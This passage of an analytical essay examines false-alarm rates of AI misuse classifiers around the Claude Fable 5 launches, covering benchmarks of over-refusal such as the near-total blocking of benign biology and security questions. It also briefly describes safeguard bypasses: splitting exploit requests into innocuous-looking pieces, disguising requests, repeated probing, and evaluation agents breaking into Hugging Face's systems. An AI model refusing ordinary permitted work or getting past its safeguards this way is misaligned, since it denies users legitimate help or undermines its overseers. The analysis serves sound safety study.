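Published rates also differ in what they are a share of. A request is one message to the model, together with its answer. A conversation or session may contain dozens of requests, and one person may hold many sessions in a month. If a classifier flags a share q of requests, and every request has the same independent chance of a flag, then the share of sessions with at least one flag is

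1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where n is the number of requests in a session. With q at 0.05% and 50 requests per session, this comes to about 2.5%. Someone who holds 20 such sessions in a month sends 1,000 requests and has a 39% chance of at least one flag. So a classifier that interrupts one request in 2,000 could still interrupt two regular users in five every month.

Flags probably cluster in particular conversations and accounts. People often rephrase a request after a refusal and try again, and some users work on sensitive subjects every day. Anthropic's newer classifiers judge each answer in the context of the whole conversation, so a suspicious-looking passage early on may trigger several flags later. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so one suspicious exchange could lead to more refusals.

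With clustering, the same number of flags falls on fewer sessions. If m is the average number of flags in each affected session, then

share of sessions affected = (n × q) / m

A system that flags 0.05% of requests would flag 25 of the 50,000 requests in 1,000 sessions of 50 requests each. If each flag falls in a different session, the flags affect 25 sessions, or 2.5%. If each affected session has five flags, they affect five sessions, or 0.5%. At the extreme, where the system flags every request in an affected session, the share of sessions affected equals the share of requests flagged, 0.05%.

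The table compares three patterns, all with 0.05% of requests flagged, 50 requests per session and 20 sessions per user each month. In the last row, 1% of users receive all the flags, so 5% of their requests are flagged.

| Pattern of flags | Sessions affected | Users affected in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5% | 39% |
| In groups of five within a session, otherwise random | 0.5% | 9.5% |
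| All among 1% of users, but random for them | 0.9% | 1% |

The last row has the fewest affected users, but each of them is flagged in about 92% of sessions and may find the service hard to use. Cunningham and colleagues found that the first stage of their final system, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is some evidence that real flags are unevenly distributed.

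Claude Fable 5 is also hard to compare with Anthropic's older models because their flag rates use different units. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*, Anthropic's early data from June 2026 showed a switch to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The earlier rate was 0.05% of requests, so the size of any increase depends on how many requests each session had and how many were flagged. If sessions had 50 requests and each affected session had one flag, 5% of sessions would be 0.1% of requests, twice the earlier rate. If the system flagged every request in the affected sessions, the rate would be 5% of requests, a hundred times the earlier rate. The published figure is not enough to determine where in this range the actual rate falls.

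Much of any increase would have been deliberate, because Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, and a wider safety margin than earlier models. The June figure is out of date, because Anthropic changed the biology classifier in August and reported that biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its tests.

A long answer also has more chances to trigger a false alarm than a short one, because Anthropic's system scores an answer repeatedly as the model writes it and stops if any score passes the threshold. If an answer had 1,000 independent scoring points, a false-positive rate of 0.05% per answer would allow only one error in every two million scores. In practice the scores are not independent, and Cunningham and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging over 16 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) in training and using a similar running average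 in operation. OpenAI's agent, which browses websites and runs programs for its users, has several checks in each turn, covering the user's message, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer, so a single long session may involve hundreds of checks.

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a safeguard on Fable 5 that limits the model's effectiveness by means such as altering the prompt. It is separate from the classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic published an estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all of the affected requests, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their traffic. The share would be smaller if they sent more than average.

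## Flag rates among benign biology, chemistry and security requests

False alarms can be spread as unevenly across subjects as across organisations. A classifier for biological weapons is unlikely to flag a cake recipe or a holiday plan, so most of the harmless requests it stops will be about biology. Biologists care about the flag rate for biology requests, which is hard to estimate from the published average without knowing biology's share of the traffic.

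### The overall rate as a weighted sum

Sort the requests in a stream into kinds, so that each request belongs to exactly one. If the first kind makes up a share s₁ of the traffic and the classifier flags a share r₁ of it, and so on for the others, the overall flag rate is

q = (s₁ × r₁) + (s₂ × r₂) + … + (sₙ × rₙ)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of all requests, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured on Anthropic's traffic, and every flagged request is about a subject that makes up 1% of the total. The flag rate within that subject is 0.05% / 1%, or 5%. A scientist who sends 20 requests a day on the subject loses an average of one answer a day, while people who never ask about it lose none.

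Suppose a company's classifier blocks 90% of requests on a subject that makes up 3% of traffic. This adds 2.7 percentage points (3% × 90%) to the overall block rate. If the classifier blocks nothing else, more than 97% of requests go through, yet the service is nearly useless for work on that subject.

The flag rate for any one kind of request is at most q / s, the overall flag rate divided by that kind's share of traffic, because no term in the sum can be negative. If the overall rate is 0.05%, a classifier can flag at most 0.1% of requests on a subject that makes up half the traffic. The limit is 5% for a subject with 1% of the traffic. If a speciality makes up 0.05% of the traffic or less, the company could block every request in it without exceeding the overall rate.

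Very common kinds of request can add many flags even at a low rate, as in this invented example.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Flag rate | Added to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 3% | 90% | 2.70% |
| Security | 2% | 40% | 0.80% |
| Routine coding | 35% | 1% | 0.35% |
| Everything else | 60% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.86% |

Biology and chemistry requests account for 70% of the flags. But if a change to the classifier raised the flag rate for routine coding from 1% to 3%, the overall rate would rise by 0.7 percentage points, almost as much as all the security requests contribute.

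Within a narrow subject, the flag rate is also a less reliable estimate of the false-positive rate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and all of these attempts are in a subject that receives 1% of traffic. They then make up 1% of that subject's requests. If the classifier catches them all and flags 5% of the subject's requests, a fifth of its flags are correct, and the false-positive rate is about 4%.

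### How much of the traffic is about biology

Anthropic's announcements about Claude Fable 5 don't give the share of conversations that are about biology, and neither does OpenAI's description of its biology filter. But Anthropic's announcements include enough information to estimate a rough upper limit on that share.

When Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Two months later, Anthropic said the launch version had "almost all biology queries blocked". If 90% of sessions with a biology question triggered a fallback, those sessions made up at most 5.6% of the total (5% / 90%). If only 60% did, the maximum is 8.3%. The true share was probably well below either figure, because the 5% also included fallbacks for chemistry, security and suspected attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers.

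This ceiling applies only to the people whose sessions Anthropic counted. Anthropic published the figure on launch day, so those sessions must have taken place before the public had the model. The early customers named in the announcement include a payments company and a trading firm, which have little reason to ask about viruses.

A topic's share of requests on one service is a poor guide to the flag rate on another, because the mix of topics could be very different. Suppose the same classifier blocks 90% of biology requests on two services. On a coding tool where biology makes up 0.5% of requests, this adds 0.45 percentage points to the overall flag rate. On a chat service where people ask about their symptoms and homework, and biology makes up 6%, it adds 5.4 points. The classifier would appear 12 times worse on the second service, although it blocks biology requests at the same rate on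 both.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it widened them to cover most of biology, for two reasons. It had become worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research, as well as novices asking for recipes. Its models had also become better at scientific work. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies better than specialised protein models did. A gene-therapy company would want this ability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

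The classifiers soon affected several groups' independent tests of Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a composite of ten tests, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

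Vals AI's scores show how an average can mislead. Vals AI scored the model twice, once letting Opus 4.8 answer the questions the model refused and once counting every refusal as a failure.

| Test | Opus answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Vals index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, but the science score fell by almost 38 percentage points, which moved the model from second place to 94th. A refusal lowers the score only if Opus would have answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least about 38% of the science questions.

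The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Their published pass rates do not fit this figure well. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus took over, for a combined 22.0%. If the combined rate is a simple average over tasks, Opus took over in only about 15% of them. The evaluators may have counted refusals differently from tasks that Opus took over.

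None of these percentages estimates how often ordinary users encountered a fallback. Benchmark designers choose how many science questions to include, so Artificial Analysis could have raised or lowered its 8% by changing the mix. The near-total refusal rate for biology is more informative because it covers a single subject and is consistent with Anthropic's account of the launch.

Some of the evidence on security comes from individual complaints. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, told TechCrunch that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. These reports show that false alarms happened but not how often, because people rarely post about requests that worked.

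A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that, in their experience, legitimate security prompts set off the safeguards much more often than the false-positive rate of roughly 5% that Anthropic had reported, especially when the prompts contained routine terms such as "CVE" (the label for a catalogued software flaw). Both can be true, because Anthropic's figure was the share of all sessions, on any subject, that had a fallback. A security team could see fallbacks in most of its sessions without moving that average much.

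In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz defended the launch by arguing that users could keep using Opus 4.8 as before. Without Fable 5, they would in practice have used Opus 100% of the time instead of falling back to it 5% of the time. This is a good argument for releasing the model with crude safeguards instead of holding it back. Even a biologist who had nearly every question diverted to Opus was little worse off than before, though Fable 5 offered them almost no benefit.

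The argument works less well for software built on the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus answered flagged requests automatically, but flagged requests sent through the API were refused unless the developer had turned on the fallback. A refusal halfway through a long automated task can waste all the work before it. The comparison with Opus also sets a low standard, because it would justify almost any false-positive rate below 100%.

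### The safety margin and the redeployment

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the new models. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the new security classifier that the company trained before restoring access on July 1. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

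By Anthropic's account, these extra false alarms prevented little harm. In its tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Blocking a request does little good if the attacker can get the answer from another model. Anthropic had a direct interest in playing down the bypass, although it says government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards also considered both extraordinarily strong.

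Anthropic said that the bypass had worked only on requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked out of caution. A margin helps because many attacks make a harmful request look somewhat more innocent. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 0.8 to 0.4. With the threshold at 0.5, the disguised request gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block it, but would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.5.

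The margin produces more false positives when more harmless requests fall within it. Henderson found the same effect in cargo screening, where a modest drop in the threshold caused whole pallets of ordinary goods to be flagged as threats. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model, knowing that this would block many more benign requests.

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of the security work that the classifiers were meant to block and allow.

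| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
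| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, studying for certifications | Allow, apart from false positives in the safety margin |

Most of the look-alikes for a screen meant to find attackers are in the middle two rows. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, do much the same things as attackers. Anthropic said the difference was who did the work and with what authorisation, and that it would block such requests until it could better limit access to trustworthy users. Blocking a penetration tester, even one with a signed contract, therefore counts as a correct decision, as blocking the vaccine researcher did in OpenAI's test.

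A high flag rate in the benign row would affect the most people. Many programmers debug code every day, and few of them write exploits, so a small increase in the flag rate for debugging can add more false alarms than a large increase for exploit writing. Anthropic did not say how much the new classifier raised the rate for routine coding.

According to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent during its absence. An outside testing group then found that the model had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

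### The August rewrite

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. People could now expect answers to most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical work.

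Requests in fields such as virology still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The 85% is an average too, and it is possible for such a large improvement to leave professionals no better off. Suppose everyday questions make up 90% of biology requests and professional ones 10%, and that the launch version blocked 95% of both. If the new classifier blocks 5% of the everyday questions and still blocks 95% of the professional ones, the flag rate for biology as a whole is

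(90% × 5%) + (10% × 95%) = 14%

That is 85% below the original 95%, although researchers have as many requests blocked as before. These shares are invented, but the pattern fits an update that unblocked everyday questions but not professional research.

The announcement gives no miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the classifier fails to flag. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, and that its classifiers must withstand attempts to bypass them. A company can cut false alarms by 85% by raising the threshold for flagging, which also lets more harmful requests through, or by training a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones. Anthropic described doing the second, and its detailed account of the rewrite makes that believable. But without miss rates from before and after the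 change, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from letting more harmful requests through. The retuned radiation monitors at American ports are hard to judge for the same reason.

### Later versions

Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, but changed the security ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (2026), the new classifiers let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block them from doing so in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches customers. Defenders normally have their own source code and attackers often do not, so the rule uses a difference between the two groups that is visible in the request. It still blocks some harmless users, because people also have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

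For this release, Anthropic tested for false positives on samples of real traffic. It took security-related sessions from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had an AI model judge which were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these defensive sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

This comes much closer to measuring look-alikes than invented prompts would, because real users wrote the requests. But the AI judge could mistake a well-disguised attack for defensive work, or defensive work for an attack. People may also have given Opus different tasks than they would give a stronger model. The result is a flag rate within defensive security work and does not measure how much of Fable's traffic is such work.

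The system card also reports on detection, which the August announcement on biology did not. The classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's security test set, but a test that a classifier passes completely cannot show whether a later version has become slightly worse. Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker that could make 400 attempts at each task, backtracking to try another approach whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

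Outside testers from Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known exploits. They never obtained a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they succeeded by splitting the job into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, then using a weaker model to help turn the results into an attack. Blocking such pieces would also block the ordinary programming work they resemble.

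Fable 5.1 also allows an unusually clean measurement of how much false alarms lower performance. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, so any real difference between their scores must come from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands into a computer, paddo reports a gap of 5.1 points. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to security safeguards that reacted to tasks unrelated to security. The flag rate could be higher than 5.1%, because Opus 4.8 takes over flagged tasks and may still complete some of them. If it completes half of those that Mythos would have completed, for instance, the classifiers must have diverted at least 10% of all tasks.

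Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the general version still has strong biology and security safeguards, and that organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's recently expanded verification programmes.

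The two reductions can't be multiplied to show that 15% × 45%, or about 7%, of the original biology fallbacks remain, because the August figure covers biology alone and the November figure covers blocked requests in general. If most of the later improvement was in coding, biologists may have seen no change since August. Anthropic also hasn't published a launch rate for biology alone, so there is no baseline to which the reductions could be applied.

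### Benchmarks of over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a request that touches on a sensitive subject but is appropriate to answer. Researchers measure it by writing or collecting harmless prompts, sending them to a model and counting the refusals. Sharma and colleagues used one such set, OR-Bench, to tune their classifiers. Anthropic has its own set, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The Fable 5.1 system card gives the following refusal rates for benign prompts.

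| Model | Without a system prompt | On Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

A system prompt contains standing instructions a company gives the model before the user's first message. On Claude.ai these include safety instructions, which made every model refuse more harmless prompts but also improved the handling of harmful ones. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful prompts without the instructions and to 99.53% with them.

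Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that guard its models in normal use. Fable 5 therefore appears to refuse only about one benign prompt in 170 on Claude.ai, even though Anthropic had launched it with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. The test accurately measures the model's own refusals, but those were a minor source of false alarms. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra did include the safeguards.

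*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report posted online, is the most detailed test of Fable 5's classifiers by subject, but also the most weakly sourced. It tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, sending each question separately. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

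| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about which human senses detect chemicals. Neither is dual-use. The biology results agree with Vals AI's finding of near-total refusals, and Vals AI is a better source because it is an established organisation that publishes its results under its own name.

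Fifteen questions per subject are too few to compare subjects precisely. The author emphasised that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the classifiers were equally likely to block both. The classifiers blocked no computer security questions, but they could still have a moderate false-positive rate in that subject. If they blocked 10% of such questions, all 15 would get through about a fifth of the time.

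Vals AI found almost the opposite for security, with nearly every question refused. The type of question may explain the difference. Security exam questions test knowledge of concepts, and Anthropic lists education among the benign uses it does not mean to block. A test that asks a model to find or exploit a flaw falls under the categories Anthropic does mean to block. Both results could be correct, in which case the flag rate for security depends on the kind of request.

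The headline figure, that the classifiers blocked 36% of benign questions, mostly reflects the choice of subjects. Half of the questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine, and the classifiers blocked 72% of those and none of the rest. If only a tenth of the questions had been in those subjects, the overall figure would have been about 7%.

Because all of OR-Bench's harmless prompts sound harmful, it is useful for comparing two classifiers, but the share of those prompts that a classifier flags is almost no help in estimating how often it would flag ordinary conversations. Every benchmark of this kind has the same limitation.

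Adjusting for topic shares solves only part of the problem. If biology, chemistry and medicine made up 3% of a service's traffic, the 72% flag rate in the unsigned test would imply that the classifiers flag about 2.2% of all requests (3% × 72%). This estimate assumes that people's real questions in those subjects resemble exam questions. Many will be about a rash, a prescription or a child's homework, and a few will be about growing a virus. A classifier could flag each of these at a very different rate from multiple-choice exam questions.

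## Whether the cargo argument holds for AI queries

Even a perfect count of flagged questions would not settle whether a misuse classifier is workable. Henderson got from a count to a verdict on cargo scanners with the help of several assumptions. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Every threat that matters shows a signature the screen can measure.
2. The traffic in the survey resembles the traffic the screen will inspect.
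3. The survey contains almost no real threats, so nearly every flag is a false alarm.
4. A second check can separate the look-alikes from the threats.
5. The screen is acceptable if its average flag rate is within the alarm budget.

If all five hold, a researcher can count the flags in a sample of traffic, compare the count with the budget and say whether the screen would work. People who think AI classifiers are already good enough can make the same argument, since Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of requests, a fortieth of the 2% that ports have tried to stay under.

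### Signatures in metal and in text

Uranium and plutonium are dense whatever a smuggler does to them. Henderson judged that reshaping the material so that the beam passed through less of it would be difficult or impossible in many cases. The parts of an assembled bomb have to stay in a fixed arrangement. Rearranged material would need more shielding to hide its radiation, which would make the whole object look larger on a radiograph.

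Even in cargo screening, the premise holds only for complete weapons and heavy shielding, not for material smuggled a little at a time.

Physics does not limit how people word a request. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) points out that a classifier that reads only the request can miss a harmful one that is framed innocently, because the harm appears only in the answer. The natural solution is to have a classifier screen the answer too, because someone who wants dangerous instructions has to receive them in some form.

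Cunningham and colleagues' tests partly support this reply. When a single classifier read each answer together with the request, testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts. The earlier design, which judged requests and answers separately, had more than twice that rate, but a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. The team applied two disguises to graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% without a disguise, 49% with one and 32% with the other. Guessing would score 25%. An attacker who hides from the classifier may therefore get worse help. But unlike a smuggler, who is bound by the laws of physics, an attacker can look for a better disguise. The two disguises tested reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and the team expected attackers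 to find others that reduced it less.

Some misuse leaves no trace even in the answer. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing. The malicious content is in the web page or attachment that a phishing email tricks someone into opening, not in the email's text. The model writes that text without access to the page or attachment, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. A similar problem arises when someone divides a harmful project into ordinary technical questions, each of which a student might ask.

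Reviewing whole accounts can recover some of the missing signature. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an account may have made hundreds of requests, which give a reviewer much more evidence than a single request. But the look-alikes are then accounts rather than requests. A doctoral student in virology may ask hundreds of questions that together resemble a weapons project, and we cannot use a flag rate for single requests to work out how many such accounts exist.

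The premise is therefore close to true for detailed weapons instructions, where the attacker needs the text itself. It is false for phishing and doubtful for long projects in which the attacker needs a little ordinary help at every step.

### Research services and changing habits

Henderson warned that a port near a mine might receive too much dense ore for the method to work. A service for research laboratories has much the same problem. A classifier that flags one molecular biology request in ten may flag very little of a general chat service's traffic. But if molecular biology requests make up 40% of a research service's traffic, the classifier flags at least 4% of all its traffic, which would be too high for most ports.

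A company can deal with this by surveying each service separately, as Henderson wanted researchers to do for each port. Traffic that changes because of the screen is harder to survey. An importer cannot make granite less radioactive and will probably keep shipping it, but an AI user can reword a question, switch to another company's model or stop asking.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), the company found that leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, so it switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

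When frustrated users leave, the flag rate falls. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them about security, and its classifier flags half of the security requests and nothing else.

| Situation | Security requests | Flagged | Overall flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50% |
| After 80% of security users leave | 200 | 100 | 0.10% |
| After the classifier improves and they return | 1,000 | 250 | 0.25% |

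The overall rate falls by four-fifths when the users leave, even though the classifier has not changed, because most of the people it wrongly flagged have gone. In the last row, the company has halved the share of security requests it flags, yet its overall rate has more than doubled. Anyone who watched only the overall rate would take the first change for an improvement and the second for a setback, when the opposite is true.

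Attackers are usually too few to move the flag rate much, but they can adapt far faster than smugglers. A smuggler loses the material if officers open the container, while an AI user learns within seconds whether a request got through and can easily try again. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts, and attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To cut that chance to 5%, the classifier would have to catch 99.7% of attempts. However, 20 attempts at the 95% rate would also produce about 19 flags, so a company that monitors accounts may be able to suspend the attacker's account in time.

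A classifier that has to withstand this kind of probing needs a wider safety margin, which catches more harmless users. Anthropic described this trade-off when it apologised for an invisible safeguard that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. The company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while it could target invisible ones "more narrowly" and ship them quickly with "very few false positives" (statement reproduced on a software blog by Willison, 2026). Anthropic then made the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

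A misuse classifier's false-positive rate depends partly on how hard attackers are trying to beat it, so a rate measured in a month with few attacks may not last. This is an important difference from cargo screening, where Henderson's count of dense objects would be the same however many smugglers had studied the scanner.

### Real threats in the sample

Henderson could treat every match as a false alarm because hardly anyone ships nuclear weapons, but AI misuse is more common. Anthropic says that people who train other models on its models' answers to copy their abilities often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. Other people try to get past the safeguards out of curiosity, and it is not obvious whether to count them as threats or look-alikes.

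This matters less than it might seem for deciding whether a screen is practical, because the flag rate is still an upper limit on how much harmless traffic the screen stops. A company that can handle all the flagged queries can handle the false alarms among them.

The problem is greater when someone compares two surveys. Suppose a classifier flags 500 requests in a million in the first survey, and a copying campaign adds 1,000 more during the second. The flag rate triples to 0.15%, although the classifier stops no more harmless users than before. When the campaign ends, the rate falls and the classifier appears to have improved. Companies that publish changes in their flag rates would need to remove such campaigns from the count first.

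### Identical requests from different people

Customs officers can resolve an ambiguous radiograph by opening the container. When a misuse classifier flags a query, the second check is usually a more capable model or person reading the same text, which does not help with some requests.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) gives the simple example of the question "What documents are needed to verify someone's identity?" Either a notary preparing for a signing or a thief planning to impersonate someone might ask it. Biology has many similar cases. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Scientists also isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

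Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a system judging only content will go wrong wherever the company draws the line. It will refuse some legitimate users and answer some attackers. In terms of error rates, suppose researchers and attackers send exactly the same words. A rule that depends only on the words must treat both groups alike, so if it flags a share x of the researchers' requests, it flags the same share of the attackers':

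detection rate = false-positive rate = x

The ratio d / f, the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat, is then 1, so an alarm on these requests is no evidence of a threat. In the cargo example, an alarm raised the odds 45-fold.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, including 1,000 dual-use questions that look the same whoever sends them. Researchers send 995 of these and attackers send five. Another five attackers openly ask for something dangerous. A classifier that read text perfectly would catch the five open requests and clear all the others except the 1,000 dual-use questions, which the company would still have to decide how to handle.

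| Rule for the 1,000 dual-use questions | Researchers' requests refused | Attackers' requests answered | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Refuse half at random | about 498 | 2.5 on average | 75% |
| Refuse all | 995 | 0 | 100% |
| Answer only verified users | about 100 | 0.5 on average | 95% |

The last row assumes that verification lets in 90% of the researchers and 10% of the attackers. A better classifier would not change the first three rows. Refusing all the dual-use questions would turn away every researcher who asks one, even though the overall false-positive rate would be only 0.1%.

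Verification does better here because it uses information that is not in the text. Wybitul proposes a system in which a classifier identifies which risky subject an answer belongs to, such as advanced virology, and the service then checks whether the user has the credentials for that subject. The classifier would not have to infer the user's purpose, but the system would depend heavily on the vetting. Anthropic says it manually vets the users it exempts from its weapons classifiers, examining whether the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and has good information security.

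Users can also describe themselves in the request, but anyone can make the same claims. Saebo and colleagues tested such claims by adding one of four introductions to requests for help with software flaws. In these, the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment, working on a company's security team, testing a client's systems or benchmarking AI models. The introductions barely changed how three of the five models responded. Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, down from 53% to between 37% and 51%, depending on the introduction. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, down from 55% to between 21% and 51%.

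*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests how revealing a purpose changes a model's response. Its prompts include a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of each task, with the same subject and a similar level of detail. It recommends full help with the benign version and limited help with the ambiguous one. Like fallback to a weaker model, limited help is a compromise between answering and refusing. But an attacker can hide their purpose by sending the ambiguous version, or even the benign one, and will get the same answer as a researcher.

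### Judging the danger of the answer

A company could judge a request by how dangerous the answer would be in anyone's hands, rather than by the user's intent. Saebo and colleagues built their benchmark around this idea. Each of its 430 tasks is based on a software flaw and has three requests: find and explain the flaw, write a minimal demonstration that it exists, and write a working attack. The team classed every explanation as safe and every attack as risky. Demonstrations differ in how much work they leave for an attacker, so three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that leave less. The team treated scores of 1 and 2 as safe.

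The scores seem to track danger. When two AI models received demonstrations with a score of 4, one model's successful attacks rose from 15 out of 27 to 26, and the other's rose from 21 to 26.

Commercial safeguards mostly failed to separate the safer demonstrations from the riskier ones. Five of the seven closed models, which are available only through a company's service, refused every risky request, but they also refused all 157 safer demonstrations and between 28% and 62% of safe requests overall. Claude Opus 4.8 refused safer demonstrations more often than risky ones (93% versus 76%). Almost all the refusals came from the companies' filters and fallbacks rather than the models themselves.

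Each model's score was the share of safe requests it answered plus the share of risky requests it refused, minus one. A crude rule that answers every request for an explanation and refuses everything else would score 0.733. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that score, at 0.724. It refused only five requests for an explanation, so its safeguards behaved almost exactly like the rule.

Better classifiers could probably improve on this, but disagreements among the experts suggest a limit. Two experts who scored the same demonstration agreed on whether it was safe or risky only 82% of the time, whereas two officers looking into an open container would rarely disagree about whether it held a bomb.

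Companies can also wait for evidence from outside the conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an actual attack, such as a disinformation campaign using a model's text, can serve as evidence of intent. They consider finding misuse afterwards a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. This is a good approach to misuse that does limited damage each time, because suspending the account may prevent the next attack, but it is a poor substitute for screening when a single successful attack could kill many people.

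### When the average hides the loss

False alarms also affect some shippers more than others. Officers using Henderson's method would open a stone importer's containers far more often than a toy importer's. But they would release the stone after finding it, so the importer would lose time and money but keep the goods. If each inspection costs $1,000 and a container's contents are worth $50,000, an importer whose containers are all opened loses 2% of their value. If a classifier blocks every request a virologist makes, the virologist loses all the benefit of the model except what a weaker model can provide.

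An average flag rate gives these losses equal weight. A company could instead multiply each group's share of traffic, s, by its flag rate, r, and by the average loss from each flag, F:

expected loss per request = (s₁ × r₁ × F₁) + (s₂ × r₂ × F₂) + … + (sₙ × rₙ × Fₙ)

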